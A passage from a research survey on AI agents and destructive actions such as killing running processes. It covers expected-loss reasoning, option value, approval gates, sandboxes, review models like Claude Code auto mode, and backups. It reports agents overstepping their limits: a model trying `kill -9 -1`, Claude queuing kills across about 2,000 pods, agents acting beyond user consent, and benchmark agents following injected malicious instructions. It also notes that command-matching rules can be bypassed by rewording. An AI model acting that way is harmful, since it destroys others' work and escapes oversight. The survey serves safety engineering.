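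In one example, an agent has already sent a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asks for an outdoor barbecue. The agent keeps its eight earlier steps, compensates for the proposal and continues. Across 144 runs per method, this approach wasted an average of 0.78 steps, compared with 11.41 for starting again. A model rated the results of the two methods similarly, at 3.07 and 3.17 on a five-point scale.

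The test favoured the method because the new instruction always contradicted the first compensable or irreversible action and arrived immediately after it, so the agent rarely had more than one step to discard. When Zhai and colleagues sent the instruction after all such actions had finished, using a scripted stand-in for the model, the waste rose to 2.10 steps, compared with 7.67 for starting again. The tools were also simulated and already labelled with the correct class. A language model judged only whether an earlier action conflicted with the new instruction, not whether the action could be undone.

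In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) use a small model to assess the changes made by an agent that has strayed from its task. The model lists the changes, reads the documentation of the tools involved and sorts the changes into reversible and irreversible ones. Another model grades the answers from 0 to 1. After training, the average grade for this step rose only from 0.72 to 0.78 with Granite 3.3 2B, while the grade for recognising that the agent had strayed rose from 0.66 to 0.95.

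Even the 0.78 figure reflects only a grading model's judgment of whether an answer was plausible and well grounded, so it is not an accuracy rate. El Hamraoui and colleagues warn that the grading model could miss an inverse command that the small model had invented. They did not run any inverse commands. Their system refers every case with a completed change to a person, whatever its label.

### Stopping an unknown process

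Suppose an agent proposes "kill 4127" and knows only that process 4127 is a busy Python program. The process could be a preview server that restarts in a second or sweep.py. The agent would normally run the command through a general shell tool, whose name gives almost no information about the command's effect.

| Method | Basis for its answer | Likely answer for both processes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave no Trace | Earlier attempts to restart similar processes | Allow |
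| Relative reachability with a simple model | Whether the agent can get back to "running" | Allow |
| Order of events | Whether "running" has followed "not running" before | Allow |
| Reversibility Classes | The declared class, or R4 if there is none | Ask |
| POLAR | Whether the list contains an inverse for stopping a process | Block, or allow if "start" is listed |
| A model that reads documentation | The manual's description of the command | Uncertain, but "start" may look like an inverse |

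Each method gives the same answer for the preview server and for sweep.py because its inputs don't distinguish them. The methods that learn from experience are the most dangerous in this case, since every apparently successful restart makes them more confident. Documentation can mislead in a similar way. For example, the systemd manual describes a command to stop a service and another to start it, but the second restores only the service's status.

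Reversibility Classes protects sweep.py because its default doesn't depend on knowing what is in memory, but it also interrupts the user over every preview server. An organisation could reduce these interruptions by documenting an exception for servers that the agent started and that keep nothing important in memory.

POLAR's conditional entries could cover a similar exception. The list might include starting a process as the reverse of stopping it, but only if the program reloads all its important data from disk. Someone would have to write that condition, and the agent would have to inspect the process to check it. sweep.py would fail the check because its results exist only in memory.

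## How sure must an agent be before it acts?

Even after inspecting a process, an agent often lacks a fact it needs to decide whether to stop it. For example, it may have found a recent checkpoint but not know whether the job could resume from it. The agent can still decide by comparing what it would gain by stopping the job with what it might destroy, weighting each by its likelihood.

### Belief and expected loss

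*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes an agent's uncertainty as a belief state, which gives a probability to every state the world might be in. The agent needs these probabilities as well as the most likely state, because it should often act differently when it is 70% sure than when it is 98% sure.

Let *b*(*s*) be the probability of state *s*, and let *C*(*s*) be the cost of recovering or replacing what the action would destroy in that state. The expected loss is

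Σ *b*(*s*) × *C*(*s*)

added up over all the possible states. On this rule, the agent should act only if it expects to gain more than it loses.

Suppose an unknown job has been running for 31 hours on eight GPUs, so it has used 248 GPU-hours. Stopping it would gain 10 GPU-hours, perhaps by letting an urgent job start sooner. The agent has found a checkpoint that is 20 minutes old. If the checkpoint is usable, stopping the job loses 20 minutes on eight GPUs, or about 2.7 GPU-hours. If it isn't, all 248 are lost. An agent that is 70% confident in the checkpoint has an expected loss of

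0.7 × 2.7 + 0.3 × 248 ≈ 76 GPU-hours

The agent should therefore leave the job running, even though the checkpoint is probably good. If it were 98% confident, the expected loss from stopping would be about 7.6 GPU-hours, which is 2.4 less than from letting the job run. The break-even confidence is (248 − 10)/(248 − 2.7), or about 97%. It is this high because a correct stop saves only 7.3 GPU-hours, after subtracting the lost 20 minutes, while a mistaken one loses a net 238.

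Leaving out a small factor, such as restart time, can change the answer. If the job needs 20 minutes to start up again, stopping it wastes another 2.7 GPU-hours even with a good checkpoint, and the break-even confidence rises to about 98%.

### What an inspection is worth

An agent that is 70% confident the checkpoint is usable, and can't check further, leaves the job running and gains nothing. If it could find out for certain, it would have a 70% chance of learning that it can stop the job and gain 7.3 GPU-hours. Otherwise it would leave the job running. A perfect inspection therefore gains an average of 0.7 × 7.3, or about 5.1 GPU-hours. Even if all eight GPUs sit idle during a one-minute inspection, only 0.13 GPU-hours are lost.

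| Confidence in the checkpoint | Expected loss from stopping | Best choice without inspecting | Value of a perfect inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 76 | Leave it running | 5.1 |
| 97% | 10 | Nearly equal | 7.1 |
| 98% | 7.6 | Stop it | 4.8 |
| 99.9% | 2.9 | Stop it | 0.24 |

(All losses and values are in GPU-hours.)

An inspection is most useful when the agent's confidence is near the break-even point. It can still be worthwhile when the agent is already confident enough to act, because it might prevent a very damaging mistake.

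Real inspections are imperfect, so the agent has to update its belief without becoming certain. For an inspection *a* that doesn't change the process, the rule that Kaelbling and colleagues give reduces to

*b*′(*s*) = *O*(*s*, *a*, *o*) × *b*(*s*) / Pr(*o*)

Here *O*(*s*, *a*, *o*) is the chance of seeing result *o* if the true state is *s*, and Pr(*o*) is the overall chance of that result. Suppose the agent loads the checkpoint in a separate process. A usable checkpoint loads cleanly 95% of the time, and an unusable one does so 10% of the time, perhaps because only the optimizer state is missing. If the checkpoint loads cleanly, the agent's confidence that it is usable rises from 70% to 0.665/0.695, or about 96%. This is just below the break-even point, so the agent should still leave the job running.

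A second, equally informative check would raise its confidence to more than 99%, but only if the two checks fail independently. The agent would learn almost nothing new from loading the same file again.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the value of repeated checks with an agent facing two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, and opening the other gains 10. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. The best long-run policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65% reliable, the difference must be five.

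Inspection can't help an agent tell two situations apart if everything it may read looks the same in both. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that the agent is then equally likely to act in either situation before it asks a question. If sweep.py and a preview server look identical to an agent, telling it to be cautious makes it more cautious with both.

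### When it pays to wait

Expected loss, as calculated so far, compares the choices at a single moment. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that when more information will arrive later, this comparison omits the value of keeping the choice open. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. If the government waits, it can still build the road next year, but once it builds the road it can't get the forest back.

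Suppose the agent is 98% confident that the checkpoint works, and the job's owner, who knows whether it does, will be back in an hour. Stopping the job now would gain 10 GPU-hours, and stopping it in an hour would gain 8. The job saves a checkpoint every hour, so the newest one will be 20 minutes old then, as it is now.

| Choice | Expected net gain, in GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Stop the job now | 2.4 |
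| Wait an hour, learn nothing and stop it | 0.3 |
| Wait an hour, ask the owner, and stop it only if the checkpoint works | 5.2 |

Waiting to ask the owner is worth more than twice as much as stopping the job now, but the agent will stop it if it ignores what it could learn by asking.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, define the missing quantity as

option value = E[max(*B*₀, *B*₁)] − max(E[*B*₀], E[*B*₁])

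where *B*₀ is the later benefit of leaving things as they are, *B*₁ is the later benefit of acting, and E is the average over everything the decision-maker might learn. The first term describes choosing after the information arrives, and the second describes choosing without it. The difference can't be negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore the information. For the GPU job it is 5.2 − 0.3, or about 5 GPU-hours.

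The agent shouldn't count all 5 as a gain from waiting, since it could have gained 2.4 by stopping the job at once. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning if one waits, here about 5, from the net value of waiting, here 2.8.

Waiting has option value only if the action is irreversible or hard to reverse, its consequences are uncertain, and information will arrive before the later decision. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, stresses that postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. If the owner has left the company and nobody else knows about the job, waiting an hour uses 2 GPU-hours and the agent learns nothing.

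Fisher and Hanemann also assume that the decision-maker will learn the same thing whether or not it acts first. This assumption fails if the agent can only test a checkpoint by stopping the job and trying to resume it, for instance because every GPU is busy. The agent then has nothing to gain by waiting unless a GPU becomes free or somebody else can tell it whether the checkpoint works.

The original result also applied to choices that are all or nothing, or whose benefits are proportional to how much one does. Stopping a single process is all or nothing, but if there are 40 workers, an agent may be able to stop any number of them. Economists disagree about how often the result holds for choices about how much to do. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue that it holds more widely than earlier work suggested and that the exceptions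 are probably unimportant in practice.

### When waiting causes damage

Waiting can also have irreversible effects. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that the unrecoverable costs of a policy to cut pollution favour waiting, while the permanent damage that pollution may do favours acting now. Which consideration is stronger depends on the case. Pindyck cites earlier work by Kolstad in which uncertainty could justify either more or less pollution at first when the policy had unrecoverable costs.

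Suppose the GPU job is also filling a shared disk. The disk will be full in 30 minutes, and a colleague's job will then crash and lose 100 GPU-hours. Stopping the first job now gains 110 GPU-hours instead of 10, so the break-even confidence falls from 97% to 56%. An agent that is 70% confident in the checkpoint should stop the job before the disk fills rather than wait an hour for the owner to return.

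The agent should still inspect the checkpoint first. It has half an hour, and a perfect one-minute inspection would now save about 41 GPU-hours on average, because there is still a 30% chance that stopping the job would destroy 248 GPU-hours to save 110. The agent could also pause the job, which would stop the disk writes but keep the job's memory.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, says a company should invest only when the cost of delay exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting. The same rule works for an agent deciding whether to stop or change a running process. If the process is charging the wrong customers or deleting files, the harm from waiting may exceed the value of more information within seconds.

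### When the probabilities are wrong

These calculations are only as accurate as the agent's probabilities. If an agent is right only 90% of the time when it says it is 98% sure, its expected loss from stopping the GPU job is 27 GPU-hours rather than the 7.6 it calculates, so it would stop the job when it should leave it running.

Agents can greatly overestimate their chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents how likely they were to succeed at a task before, during and after it. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. The best-calibrated estimates came from asking the agent to look for bugs. By analogy, an agent might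 do better to list the reasons a checkpoint could fail than to ask itself whether the checkpoint looks usable.

An agent's tools can make overconfidence worse. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools that return noisy evidence, such as web search, systematically made agents overconfident. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes how an early mistake can make an agent highly confident in a completely wrong result. For example, an agent that looks up the wrong PID may confirm that a different job has an excellent checkpoint, and each later check would raise its confidence without reducing the risk of losing work.

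These papers study whether agents can predict success at their own tasks. Agents may be better or worse at judging whether someone else's process could be restored, which is a different skill. A developer could measure it by recording an agent's estimates for test jobs, trying to restore each job, and comparing the estimates with the outcomes.

### When the cost is unknown

Repeating the job in the example would take 248 GPU-hours, but the work may be worth much more than that to its owner, for example if a rerun would miss a deadline. If losing the work would be as bad as losing 2,480 GPU-hours, the break-even confidence rises from 97% to 99.7%.

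The agent usually can't find this out by inspecting the process. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces a test, Ask2Decide, in which only a person knows some of the facts that affect a decision. It measures the value of a question by how much worse the agent's plan could turn out if the answer stayed unknown. By this measure, asking about the deadline could be valuable, but asking for the job's name would be worthless if no answer could change what the agent does.

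If the possible loss has no upper limit, no confidence short of certainty is enough, and the expected-loss rule depends on tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion GPU-hours of work adds 1,000 GPU-hours to the expected loss, but the agent has no good way to tell one in a million from one in a billion. If a process might control medical equipment, for example, requiring a person to decide makes more sense than trying to calculate the expected loss.

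### Many small risks

If each of 100 actions has a 1% chance of destroying something irreplaceable, the chance of at least one loss is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To keep the total risk below 5%, the agent would need to limit the risk of each action to about 0.05%. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore judge an agent by the product of its chances of avoiding disaster at each step. This works even if the mistakes aren't independent, as long as each chance is calculated assuming that nothing has gone wrong so far.

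*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) similarly limits risk over an agent's whole run instead of for each tool call. This matters when several agents share a machine, because each can stay within its own limit while their combined risk becomes unacceptable.

Expected losses can be added across many actions, but the total doesn't show who bears them. Suppose an agent stops 100 jobs like the one in the example, with 98% confidence in each checkpoint. Its expected net gain is about 243 GPU-hours, but it has an 87% chance of destroying at least one job completely. The gains may go to the agent's user while the losses fall on colleagues who never agreed to the risk, and a positive average doesn't give the agent permission to impose that risk on them.

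### Treating the unknown as irreversible

An agent can avoid estimating probabilities by treating an action as irreversible unless it has established that it can recover the work. In the GPU example, it would stop the job only after confirming that the checkpoint works.

Zhao and colleagues propose a related standard, under which an agent may act only if each assumption behind the action meets one of three conditions: the agent has seen that it holds, the user has settled it or explicitly authorised the action, or the agent tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. If the action would destroy a process's unsaved results, the agent has to tell the user before acting, because the loss can't be undone.

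The worst-case rule is simple and doesn't reward overconfidence, but it can be wasteful. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to stop 1,000 jobs, 999 of which have usable checkpoints, but it can't verify any of the checkpoints. Stopping all the jobs would gain about 7,100 GPU-hours, after subtracting the work lost from the one job without a usable checkpoint. An agent following the worst-case rule gives up that gain. If it instead asks about every job and each answer takes two minutes, people spend about 33 hours answering.

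Zhao and colleagues found a similar drawback when they gave agents tasks such as cancelling a flight reservation. The search tool showed one matching reservation and reported that there were two. Across 36 older models, the agents acted anyway in 54% of trials. Telling them to do only what the user's words authorised reduced this to 9%, but also made them less likely to act when there was only one reservation and acting was correct. Without that instruction, the newest models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, always looked up the second reservation and never cancelled either one, yet still acted in 96–100% of trials when only one existed.

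A worst-case rule is less wasteful if evidence can lift it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damaged correct work after somebody falsely accused them of a mistake. One safeguard blocked destructive calls until the agent cited new, checkable evidence or a user confirmed a second time. In tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, it cut unnecessary corrections by about 72%. Simply telling the agents to find such evidence before acting cut them by about 69%.

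### Asking for help

An agent can also get information by asking a person. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose that an agent ask when the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the person's effort in answering. If a GPU-hour costs $2 and the agent is 70% confident, a reliable answer about the checkpoint is worth about $10. That would justify a short message to the owner, but not an hour of the owner's time.

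Agents often recognise too late that they should have asked. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. An agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that always refuses. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents cancelled a flight, found no suitable replacement, and only then reported a problem. Stopping a server before checking that it can restart is the same mistake. The models in this test are now at least a generation old.

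An agent that has to ask about everything saves little work, so researchers have studied whether it can learn to ask less often. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difficulty of learning without help with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent that can learn only by trying them cannot safely find out which is which, but a mentor can tell it.

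In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues proved that in the worst case an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a disaster. They also proved that if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, the agent's rate of asking can fall towards zero over time, and its total risk can approach the mentor's. The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn high rewards. In both papers, the agent asks when its situation is unlike any it has asked about before.

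This works only if an answer for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues write the assumption as

|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × ‖*x* − *x*′‖

Here μ is the chance of avoiding disaster, π(*x*) is what the mentor would do in situation *x*, and ‖*x* − *x*′‖ is the distance between the two situations. *L* is a fixed number that limits how quickly the mentor's advice can become unsafe as the situation changes.

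Hidden state can break this assumption. If the agent describes processes only by name and memory use, a preview server and sweep.py can look identical, and the agent will treat a user's permission to kill the server as covering the script too. To tell them apart, the agent has to include in its description what it learned by inspecting each process, such as who started it and whether its results are on disk. It should also record what it couldn't find out, so that it doesn't treat an answer about a process it understood as permission to kill one it doesn't.

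## What should an agent do by default before a destructive operation?

An agent should leave a process running unless its task requires stopping it. If it must stop the process, it should first save whatever it can. The procedure below combines the evidence on signals, checkpoints and inspection, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. *Confirm that the task requires the action and that the agent may take it.* A general request is not enough. In the rules for Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic does not count "clean up the repo" as permission to force-push, which can overwrite the history of a shared Git branch, but it does count "force-push this branch". Similarly, "free some memory" doesn't authorise an agent to stop the researcher's simulation.
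2. *Identify the exact target.* Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who said "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to somebody else.
3. *Look for a way to avoid stopping the process.* If another port, another machine or a short wait would let the agent finish its task, nobody has to recover anything.
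4. *Inspect the process.* The agent needs to know who started it, what it hasn't saved and what depends on it. It should also record the command, directory and environment for a possible restart.
5. *Capture what can be captured.* The agent should copy checkpoints, logs and deleted files that are still open to somewhere the action won't affect, then confirm that the copies are readable.
6. *Ask the program to save.* Many programs have a save command or an export page. The program keeps running while it saves, so the agent can check the saved file before it risks anything.
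7. *Send the gentlest signal that will work, to that process only.* This is usually SIGTERM. If a supervisor manages the process, the agent should stop it through the supervisor, which may otherwise start a new copy.
8. *Wait as long as saving takes.* The agent can estimate this from the amount of data or from earlier saves in the log. An output file that is still growing is a reason to keep waiting.
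9. *Check the result.* The process should have ended without a replacement starting, and the original problem should be gone.
10. *Use forced termination only with a stated reason.* "It hasn't exited" is not a sufficient reason, because the program may still be saving. "It has used no processor time and written nothing for ten minutes" is better, provided that the agent has also checked what the process is waiting for.
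11. *Report what was done and what may be lost.* The owner can't start recovering work without knowing that it is missing, and backups may expire in the meantime.

The effort should match the possible loss. For a preview server the agent started five minutes ago, the whole procedure may take a few seconds.

### Defaults for different kinds of process

| Kind of process | Default | What can go wrong |
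|---|---|---|
| One the agent started | Match it to the agent's own records, then send SIGTERM | It may hold results the user wants |
| One whose owner is unknown | Leave it running, work around it and ask | The agent may treat silence as permission |
| A database | Leave it running, or use its own shutdown command after checking for open transactions | A clean shutdown still discards uncommitted work |
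| A person's interactive session | Ask the person to save and close it | A session can look abandoned and still hold unsaved work |
| A hung process | Confirm that it is stuck, record the evidence, send SIGTERM and wait before considering SIGKILL | A process waiting for a disk may not end even after SIGKILL |
| One that is causing damage | Pause it or cut off its access, and alert the owner at once | The harm may continue through another program |

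PostgreSQL shows why a database needs its own shutdown command. If an agent sends SIGTERM to the main server process, PostgreSQL refuses new connections but waits for existing sessions to finish. One forgotten session can delay the shutdown for days, and an agent might conclude that the server is stuck. The command "pg_ctl stop" normally disconnects all sessions and rolls back their open transactions, so it is quicker but loses more work. The agent should find out whose transactions are open before choosing between the two.

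Pausing a process that is causing damage is often better than killing it. Suppose a billing program is charging the wrong customers and keeps its list of completed charges in memory. SIGSTOP prevents it from sending more charges and preserves the list, which somebody will need in order to issue refunds. If the program has already passed the remaining charges to another service, pausing it won't stop them, and someone has to revoke its access to the payment system. An agent without authority over the program should raise the alarm and let somebody else intervene.

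### A port already in use

Suppose a user asks an agent to preview a website, but the preview server won't start because another program is already using port 3000. A port is a number that directs network traffic to a particular program, and two programs can't normally listen on the same one.

Two common commands for freeing port 3000 are dangerous. `fuser -k 3000/tcp` sends SIGKILL by default. `kill -9 $(lsof -ti :3000)` kills every process with a connection involving port 3000, which can include the user's browser if it has a page from the server open.

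The agent should instead run "ss -ltnp 'sport = :3000'", which lists only the program listening on the port. The output shows a Node process with PID 6120. The agent learns from ps and /proc that somebody started it on Tuesday from a terminal, in a folder called survey. The agent has no record of starting it, so it treats the owner as unknown.

The user asked for a preview and didn't specify a port, so it is usually enough for the agent to start its server on port 3001 and report the new address.

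But suppose the website's login works only on port 3000, because the login service sends users back to that address. The agent then has a reason to stop the other server, so it reads the server's code. The server keeps survey answers in memory and has an export page, which returns 37 answers. The agent asks the user whether it may export the answers and stop the survey server, explaining that the preview already works on port 3001 except for the login.

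The user confirms that the survey server is theirs and agrees. The agent then takes these steps:

1. It saves the export and checks that the file contains all 37 answers.
2. It records how to start the server again.
3. In a single script, it opens a pidfd for process 6120, checks the start time, exports again in case new answers have arrived, and sends SIGTERM through the pidfd.
4. It runs ss again to see whether the port is free.

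If a new process has taken the port, a tool such as nodemon, which restarts a server when its code changes, may have started another copy. The agent should stop that tool instead of repeatedly killing the copies. In its final report, the agent should state where the answers are, how to restart the server, and that the server will start with an empty list unless someone reloads the answers.

The listing can also be misleading. If ss shows "docker-proxy", the real server is in a container. Killing the proxy would cut off connections through that port but leave the server running. If ss shows no program name, the process may belong to another user, and the agent has even less reason to stop it.

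### Isolation and supervised restart

An agent may know these defaults and still ignore them when a stuck process prevents it from finishing its task. Developers can enforce them by limiting which processes the agent can reach, requiring approval, saving state automatically, or training the model to follow them.

Limiting an agent's permissions protects other people's processes even when its judgment is wrong, because the agent can't kill a process it has no permission to signal. In *An OpenAI Model Tried `kill -9 -1` When Its Shell Hung*, Schmalbach recommends giving each agent run its own user account and the narrowest practical PID namespace, a separate set of process numbers that hides processes outside it. Then even `kill -9 -1` would reach only processes inside the agent's own account and namespace. The researcher's script, `sweep.py`, would be safe because it runs under the researcher's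 account.

When the agent needs to restart something, it asks a supervisor with wider permissions. The supervisor looks up which job belongs to that agent and restarts only that job. The agent never supplies a PID, so it can't supply the wrong one. The supervisor can also log requests, limit how often it grants them or hold them for review. But if the agent's own job is a day-long simulation, a supervised restart would still destroy any unsaved results.

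The main objection to isolating an agent is that useful tasks often require it to reach outside the isolated environment. A user who wants an agent to repair a broken service has to give it access to that service. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because users must configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Separate accounts also don't protect every shared resource. An agent with its own account can still fill a shared disk, or end a colleague's transaction if the two share a database password.

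By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox without network access and can write only to the workspace and temporary folders, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The sandbox may not work inside a Docker container. In that case, OpenAI suggests relying on the container for isolation and giving Codex full access within it, which leaves other work in the same container unprotected.

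Restrictions can also lead users to remove them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frustrated Codex users switch to full access or write very broad exceptions. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python", and such commands can run almost anything.

### Approval gates

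If a task requires the agent to access other people's processes, an approval gate can hold each risky action until somebody permits it. Gates are most practical when they hold only the actions that matter. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied agents doing simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. Only 14–18% of the agents' steps changed anything, such as by cancelling a booking. Each additional mismatch with the correct number of such steps was associated with 55–96% lower odds of success, depending on the model and the task, compared with 1–19% lower odds for steps that only read information. The scoring partly explains this gap, because the tests judge success largely by the final state of a database, which reading doesn't alter.

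SABER is a safeguard that acts before each state-changing step. A helper model reminds the agent of the relevant rules, describes the proposed action in plain language and asks the user to confirm it. SABER also shortens the conversation history so that old confirmations don't crowd out useful information. These are the success rates on versions of the tests that Cuadron and colleagues had corrected:

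| Model | Airline, without SABER | Airline, with SABER | Shop, without SABER | Shop, with SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 58.5% | 78.2% | 66.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 81.0% |

The reminder helped about as much as asking the user for confirmation. In a separate comparison on the airline tasks, Qwen3's success rate rose from 58.0% to 68.0% with reminders, 68.7% with confirmations and 78.7% with both. On the shop tasks, either one alone did better than the two together. An agent might therefore avoid many mistakes, without interrupting the user, by rereading its instructions right before a kill command.

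These models are now old, and there is little evidence for coding. On a set of programming tasks, Cuadron and colleagues could use only the reminder, and Qwen3's success rate rose from 42.6% to 45.1%. In the customer-service tests, Claude Sonnet 4 simulated the person confirming each action, so the results don't show what happens when a real person gets bored with confirming.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier account. Most prompts are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

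The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Still, the decline during a session is what we would expect if people approved by habit.

People seem to examine larger decisions more closely. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, though some of them may just want a different design. An agent that has to stop several processes might therefore get a more careful answer if it presents one plan listing the possible losses instead of asking about each command.

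Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught six of the commands it missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%. According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode by default. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

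Auto mode has prevented at least one large loss of running work. During a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The reviewing model flagged the commands before they ran.

Auto mode does worse on the mistakes that well-meaning agents make. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded what the user wanted, and it allowed 17% of them. In those cases, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

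A command is harder to review without information about the processes it affects. In Anthropic's design, the reviewing model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the commands' output. This makes it harder for the agent, or malicious text in a file, to mislead the reviewer. But if the agent runs ps and finds that process 4127 is the researcher's simulation, the reviewer doesn't receive that output. One of Anthropic's rules blocks changes to jobs the agent didn't create, but the reviewer may have no record of who created process 4127.

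Anthropic has since fixed the same problem for Git by giving the reviewer the repository's current status before a command that could discard uncommitted changes. Developers could do the same for kill commands by providing the target process's owner, start time, working directory and newest saved file.

Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review, for actions that would leave the sandbox. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustration of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and Auto-review rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an overeager agent went too far. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature blocks destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage, but it doesn't review commands that the sandbox already allows, so it doesn't protect a process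 running inside the sandbox.

Users can still require the agent to ask first. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule forces a prompt even in auto mode, and a "deny" rule blocks an action in every mode. These rules match the text of a command, so a command written differently can bypass them by accident. Anthropic warns that a rule for `git push` does not match `git -C <folder> push`. A rule for `kill` would also miss `fuser -k` or a script that calls `kill`. For firmer control, Anthropic recommends a hook, a small program that inspects the full command before it runs.

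Codex always requires approval for an outside tool that its developer has marked as destructive. This protection is only as good as the label.

### Automatic capture

Automatic backups can limit the damage when both the agent and the reviewer misjudge an action. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system that saves a file's contents and metadata before an agent overwrites or deletes it, and does the same for configuration changes. The agent can't alter these copies, and a user can restore them with one command. By default, Parallax keeps 100 copies for up to 30 days.

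Fokou tested how well Parallax blocks harmful actions, but not how well it restores files. In its default configuration, Parallax blocked 277 of 280 simulated attacks and none of 50 legitimate actions. One of the three attacks it missed deleted a file in /tmp, an action that a reviewing model had rated low-risk. A stricter configuration blocked every attack, but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. Parallax sometimes refers the decision to a person, and blocks the action if no one answers within five minutes. If an agent asks whether to stop a process and gets no answer, leaving it running is likewise a sensible default, unless the process is causing damage.

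Several coding agents now save files automatically. Google's *Checkpointing* and Cline's *Checkpoints* describe hidden Git repositories that are separate from the user's own. Claude Code keeps copies of individual files:

| Coding agent | What it saves | When it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files that it changes with its own editing tools | A checkpoint at each user prompt |
| Gemini CLI | The project's files | When the user approves a tool that changes files |
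| Cline | The project's files | Each time it changes a file or runs a command |

For Codex, OpenAI recommends starting with no uncommitted changes in Git and committing often.

None of these features copies the memory of a running process, so if an agent killed sweep.py, a rollback would restore the script but not its 4,100 results. They can't recall an e-mail or a payment either. According to Cline's documentation, the harm from a mistake falls to nearly zero. That may be true of an edit to source code, but it isn't true of a kill command.

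An agent should make its own copy of anything it is about to delete through the shell, because an undo feature may not restore it. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's rewind feature does not track changes made by shell commands or restore most edits by subagents, which are helper agents that work on part of a task. Yet one of Claude Code's permission modes, acceptEdits, lets it run the deletion command rm inside the project folder without asking. An agent in this mode could delete a simulation's results file from that folder, and rewind would not bring it back.

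Developers can also save the memory of processes running in an agent's own sandbox, as Planarian does with CRIU. On a shared machine, copying every process before each risky command would be slow, and the agent often lacks permission to do it.

### Training the model

Training can improve the agent's choices before a gate or a backup is needed. A well-trained agent would inspect a process and look for another port before proposing a kill command, even on a machine with no safeguards configured. GPT-6 Astra's low rates of destructive action in OpenAI's simulated workplaces suggest that models are getting better at this.

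Good behaviour in familiar tests may not carry over to new situations. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark unrelated to the safeguard of the same name, gave 13 models 716 tasks in realistic software projects. Some projects contained malicious instructions in their files. Others offered a risky shortcut, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. In a third group, the user's request sounded ordinary, but a note or setting in the project showed that carrying it out would be dangerous.

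Even the best-performing model had a harmful-violation rate above 54%, and no model completed more than 31.0% of the tasks safely. Some of these models had done very well on older safety tests. GPT-5.4, for example, complied with none of the harmful requests in one standard test. Learning to refuse obviously harmful requests had not taught the models to notice when an ordinary command was dangerous in a particular project.

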